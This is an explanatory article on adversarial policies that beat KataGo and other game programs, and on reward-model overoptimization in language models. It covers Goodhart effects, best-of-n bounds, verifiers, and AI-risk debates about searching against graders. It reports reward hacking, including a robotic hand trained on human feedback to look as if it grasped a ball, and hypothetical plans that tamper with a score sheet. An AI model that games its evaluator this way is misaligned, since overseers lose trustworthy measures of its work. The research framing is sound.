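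In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent and the gift adversary's from 91 percent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which made larger, more oblong rings and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Because they started from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network, the training took only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

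### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers trained it on positions that people had selected. Tseng and colleagues instead trained it against an adversary that kept learning. In each of nine rounds, KataGo first played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary. With 16 visits or more, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

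All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks. The attacks differed in details such as the size and location of the group inside the ring, but a person who could stop one could almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo apparently learned to defend against individual variations without learning what they had in common.

The training also weakened KataGo in normal play. The original network won 66 percent of games against the final defended network, which corresponds to a loss of about 115 Elo points.

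### Replacing the type of network

The programs known to lose to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks. If Wu's hypothesis is right, a network that doesn't pass information from neighbour to neighbour might not make the error. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets small patches of the board exchange information directly.

By one estimate, the program reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never trained against this program but still won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

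So convolutional networks aren't the only ones that misjudge rings. The transformer could still be counting liberties repeatedly by some other means, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They think self-play training is a likely common cause, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely have to defend a ring.

### What the defences achieved

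The table shows the strongest cyclic adversary that the researchers trained specifically against each network. Each adversary's training compute includes that of any earlier adversary it started from. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's compute is 10 percent of KataGo's here instead of 14 percent.

| Network under attack | Adversary's training cost, relative to the network's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with a larger search |
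|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% at 65,536 |

No defence stopped a newly trained adversary, but the defended KataGo networks lost less often than the undefended one, and a larger search lowered the adversary's win rate in every case with figures for two search sizes. Search and defensive training also work better together. Two further adversaries trained against the nine-round network won 81 and 91 percent of games when it used 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent when it used 4,096, and training these adversaries for longer barely improved them.

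Learning to stop a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114. The researchers see this as a reason to think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect KataGo, particularly if someone finds a way to generate them with less compute.

It is harder to estimate how much more compute a defence forces the next attack to use. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that winning 90 percent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary had passed that win rate against the undefended network after about 1,200. Yet a year later, 293 additional GPU-days were enough to win 75 percent of games against a network with more defensive training. Progress also comes in jumps. The original adversary improved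 little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches.

Tseng and colleagues also compared the adversaries with a copy of KataGo that had a fixed search budget. KataGo had to increase its search more to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy. Search protects KataGo against these attacks, but less efficiently than it improves its normal play.

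### Attacks on AlphaZero and a card-game program

Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent to beat a private copy of AlphaZero for Go. The opponent won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Nobody has tested this copy against people, but Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best.

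*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, September 2026) found a similar pattern in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Rubin trained opponents against the champion program, ByteRL, which doesn't search, and against two agents of his own that do. Because players can't see each other's cards, his agents sample possible hands and decks for the opponent, test their plans against each sample, and average the results.

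| Program under attack | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 samples | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 samples | 69.3% |

The search agents resisted much better, but search may not be the only reason, because they used different networks from ByteRL's and knew the opponent's deck. The agent with 64 samples lost more often than the one with 16, so a larger search didn't give more protection in this comparison.

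### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to attack them. Training has continued since then, producing a large network in April 2026.

If KataGo's training still includes the known attacks, its current networks probably resist the published adversaries, as the May 2024 network resisted most of the older ones. Results from 2024 can't establish whether the current networks would resist a new adversary, because the networks have changed and each earlier defence stopped old attacks but not the next one. Testing this would require training an existing adversary further against a current network and measuring its win rate at several search budgets.

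## Whether the protection carries over to learned reward models

Developers of chatbots also select for high scores from a learned evaluator. A language model, a network that writes text piece by piece, produces answers to a request, and a reward model scores them. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. Developers then use its scores in two main ways:

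- **Best-of-n:** the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score.
- **Reinforcement learning:** training adjusts the language model over many steps so that its answers score higher.

Best-of-n is the simple case from the earlier worked example, with answers as the options. It has no search tree, so an overrated answer is compared directly with the good ones.

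### Where the true score starts to fall

Asking people to judge every answer in such an experiment would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the results. They then selected for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed. The answers came from GPT-3 models, which are small and old by current standards.

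With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. After the gold score peaked, selection was therefore exploiting the proxy in the sense defined earlier.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. They measure the amount of selection by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formulas are

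best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain wears out. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
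| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. They report that the predictions were accurate.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers made almost no difference to the overoptimization. The model with 6 billion weights started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance.

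Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone would normally have kept the score rising. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher and still does so when they are already too long.

The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that the experiment can't detect, just as two copies of a game program can misjudge the same positions. The experiment also leaves out cases in which people's judgements differ from what they want.

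### A good average is not enough

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a lower bound on the damage in a worst case. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on the language model's ordinary answers, and let N be the number of answers. In the constructed case, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least

(1 − e⁻³) × √(N × ε² / 32), or about 0.17 × ε × √N.

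The loss can therefore grow with the number of answers even though the reward model's average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the language model writes one bad answer with probability 3/N. That answer appears at least once among N answers more than 95 percent of the time, but it adds only 3/N times its squared error to the average squared error. With ε at 0.05, the reward model could overrate this answer by 0.29 if N is 100, and by 0.91 if N is 1,000.

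An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't rule out such a case. The bound doesn't show that real reward models behave this badly, since that depends on where their errors fall. Gao and colleagues' curves are evidence that some get worse, at least in their artificial setup.

Value networks in Go also have rare large errors, so the difference must come from what the game and the training add to the search.

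| Condition | Go and chess | Search for high reward-model scores | How developers can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact results at the end | The rules score finished games | Fails: a finished answer gets another estimate | Formal proofs, partly with software tests |
| An opponent who punishes optimism | The other player's replies | Fails: nobody replies to the answer | A critic, if a reliable judge can settle the argument |
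| Known rules | Built in, except in MuZero | Holds for text, fails for the effects of a plan | A recorded map of what each action does |
| A prior that limits departures | Policy network | Holds at first, weakens with more selection | Fewer samples, a penalty or early stopping |
| An evaluator retrained on what search finds | Self-play | Fails if the reward model stays fixed | New labels for the selected answers |

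### Replacing the reward model with a checker

A game program that searches deeply enough reaches finished games, where the rules determine the result and the network's estimate is no longer needed. Best-of-n already works with complete answers, but the reward model can only estimate their scores, so more computing power just produces more answers with estimated scores.

Formal mathematics can avoid this problem. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. As in AlphaZero, a network guides the search and then learns from what the search finds. If the network overrates a hopeless line, the program wastes time on it, but the line never becomes an accepted proof. When a proof splits into several cases, the program must also prove all of them, so a promising case can't make up for an impossible one. This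 gives the search some of the protection that an opponent's replies give in Go.

A proof checker doesn't confirm that the formal statement matches what the person asked. If the problem was mistranslated, a valid proof can answer a different question. Software tests are a weaker check, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover.

For most reasoning in ordinary language, developers use a learned verifier that scores unfinished solutions. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) mentions rStar-Math, which learns to score steps from whether whole solutions turn out right or wrong, and ReST-MCTS*, which trains a step-by-step reward model on data from its own search. Such systems can have exact results during training, when the correct answers are known, but lack them in use, whereas Go programs have exact results in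 both.

Suppose a verifier gives an excellent score to one in 100 wrong next steps. The chance that at least one wrong step gets an excellent score is about 4 percent when there are four wrong steps, and about 98 percent when there are 400. If the program keeps only a few of the highest-scoring steps, the wrong ones can push out the correct one. Without an exact check at the end to reject the resulting solution, the program may return a wrong answer with a high score.

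A second language model that looks for flaws could take the opponent's place. It would help most if its objections were easy to verify, such as when it gives a counterexample or points out an arithmetic mistake. But if a reward model decides who won the argument, rather than fixed rules as in Go, either side can win by misleading it.

### Searching a recorded map of an app

If the task is only to write text, the rules are known, because the program can compute exactly what text results from adding a sentence. But when the answer is a plan for acting in the world, the program has no such rules and must predict the plan's effects. Errors in that prediction can mislead the search, as they misled the agent that learned to play Doom inside its own model.

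Qin and colleagues restored this condition for a program that operates phone apps. Before it receives any instructions, the program explores the apps by working towards sample goals, and records a graph of the screens it finds, the actions available on each and where they lead. When a user gives an instruction, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search on this graph, considering only the recorded actions. A small network estimates the chance of success after each action. A larger language model then checks the best paths once and fills in details.

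The network learns to value each action by the chance of success if every later action were random. Suppose the right action leads to three more choices, each with five options, only one of them right. Random play then succeeds once in 125 attempts on average, so the action is worth 0.008, while a dead end is worth exactly 0. With exact values and a fixed map, always taking the highest-valued action reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.

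But an estimation error of 0.01 could reverse the first choice. The values grow to 0.04 after one correct choice and 0.2 after two, so estimation errors are less likely to mislead the search as it nears the goal. In this respect, the task resembles a game whose ending the search can reach.

The program beat UI-TARS-7B, a strong model for operating apps, by up to 19.6 percent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. UI-TARS-7B solved about 33 percent of the tasks. The two systems differ in many ways, including the recorded map and the reusable groups of actions that the program finds in it, so this result doesn't show how much the search contributed or whether a larger search would keep helping.

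The known rules are also only as accurate as the map. If an app changes, or the program treats two similar screens as the same one, the search may plan a step that doesn't work. The program would detect at least some of these failures when it tried the step.

### Staying close to the original model

Best-of-n has a built-in prior, because all its answers come from the original language model. An answer that the model writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 samples. A high score also doesn't lead to more sampling, whereas PUCT keeps returning to a move that looks good.

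Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, their gold scores were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In its standard form, training maximises

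average score − λ × Σ y(a) log( y(a) / P(a) ),

where P is the original probability of an answer and *y* is the new one. The best solution makes *y* proportional to P × e^(score/λ). With only two possible answers, one with an original probability of 0.01 needs a score lead of 4.6λ to reach a probability of one half, and one with 0.0001 needs 9.2λ. Under PUCT, both need a lead of close to 2λ. The penalty therefore holds back very rare answers more firmly than the prior does in a game program.

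In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point didn't help. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that the result could depend on their training settings.

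Stopping early can still prevent a lot of damage if developers know where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model. When people are the judges, developers have to collect new judgements to learn that they have passed the peak.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also train the next reward model on those new judgements, which is the closest counterpart to self-play. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, people give those answers low ratings, and the next reward model learns to rate them lower.

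Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 5.0 at a distance of about 20, and moving a distance of 40 in one round lowers it to 3.1. Four rounds of 10 score 4.2 each, or 17 in total, because each round stops before the reward model becomes too unreliable.

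This is a projection, because Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment. It assumes that each new reward model works as well around its new starting point as the first did around the original language model. It also can't hold for unlimited rounds, since the formula would then predict an unlimited score. Retraining doesn't change the regressional part of the error, which α contains.

Learned reward models differ from self-play mainly in their labels. A Go program gets a correct result for every finished game with very little computation. A reward model's labels come from people, who can make the same mistake as the model. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from people watching from the same angle would have confirmed the error.

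Qin and colleagues' program retrains without human labels. In each round, it searches for ways to carry out sampled instructions, computes new values from the successes and failures in the search trees, and trains its network on those values. Searching with an untrained network finds almost nothing but dead ends, so the researchers first train the network on expert examples. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem because one side wins every game, even when both play at random.

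The program can retrain in this way because its tasks have a definite end state. It therefore has the exact results, known rules and retraining that Go and chess programs have, but no opponent. For an essay or a piece of advice, the only way to check whether the answer succeeded is to make another judgement.

### AlphaZero in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk disagree about what programs such as AlphaZero show. In a 2022 essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against building an AI that searches for the plan that a grader rates highest. If there are enough possible plans, the grader will rate some of them too highly, and a search for the highest rating selects for those plans. Turner and Baker expect this for any goal, including winning at tic-tac-toe, if a very capable system searches a large space of real-world plans.

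Go and chess programs are counterexamples to a simpler version of this argument, in which any strong search over a flawed evaluator ends up exploiting its errors. AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe perfectly with a value network that badly misjudged many positions. But it could only consider legal moves, whereas a plan in the real world could include distracting the other player or tampering with the score sheet, and no rule of the game would correct a grader that rated such a plan highly. The game results therefore do not refute Turner and Baker's actual claim, although they show that it depends on the kind of search.

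One critic replied that planning is too useful to give up, so researchers will have to make it safe. Another argued that an AI that searches less will lose to one that searches more. Turner thought the opposite, because an AI that searches through all plans wastes effort on the ones that would fool it. He said he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them.

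The game evidence partly supports both sides. KataGo gets much stronger with more search, so a developer who gives up search loses a lot of performance. But strong programs skip nearly all possible lines, and Stockfish loses strength at equal time when it must search several moves in full. Turner's few plausible plans resemble the moves to which a policy network assigns high probability.

Considering only a few plans doesn't guarantee safety. The critic who raised the point about competition added that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and dangerous ideologies. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack are similar, since it reaches the losing positions through moves that look natural.

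Others in the discussion suggested choosing plans with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, so that small errors matter less. This doesn't help with large errors. If one plan's estimate is ten units higher and the temperature is one unit, the program picks it 99.995 percent of the time, even if the estimate is wrong.

The dispute over AlphaZero itself followed Turner's 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk, such as human extinction). Turner objects to the idea, which he finds in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. He argues that in the usual methods, reward only controls how strongly each training example changes the network. A trained network may therefore have habits that earned reward in the past without seeking reward.

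A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that AlphaGo-type programs contain a part that maximises reward directly. The tree search looks for wins, guided by the networks, which then learn from its results. In the strongest form of this view, the network only stores earlier search results. Given enough time, the search would replace all the network's estimates with results computed from the rules, removing any bias in those estimates. The counterargument is that AlphaZero's search never gets that far. It maximises the estimates of a learned evaluator, so it pursues whatever the evaluator learned to value.

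Defenders of the first view also point out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, which suggests that they are optimizing for winning and not for lesser signs of success. This evidence is inconclusive because the value network also learned from wins and losses, so it would rate a safe win above a large one even without a search.

Positions where the network disagrees with the rules are a better test. In four-piece chess endings, search removed nearly all of the strong policy's mistakes, so the moves it chose mostly reflected the rules. Against the cyclic attack in Go, they mostly reflected the network's judgment, and the adversary trained by Wang and colleagues won most of its games even against very large searches. The argument about unlimited search is correct, but it doesn't describe how a program plays with the amount of search it can actually run.

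With a learned reward model, even unlimited search converges on the answer the model rates highest, because no true result replaces the model's score, as the result of a finished game does in Go and chess. More search therefore makes the system better at maximising that score, including where it is wrong.

AlphaZero's record also does little to address the worry that a capable AI might have the wrong goal. Its developers could define winning precisely, so exact rules and an opponent kept the search aimed at winning. If they had written the wrong scoring rule, the same protections would have helped the program maximize the wrong score.

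Turner's post does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a reader asked about training powerful AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea but didn't think disaster would necessarily follow.
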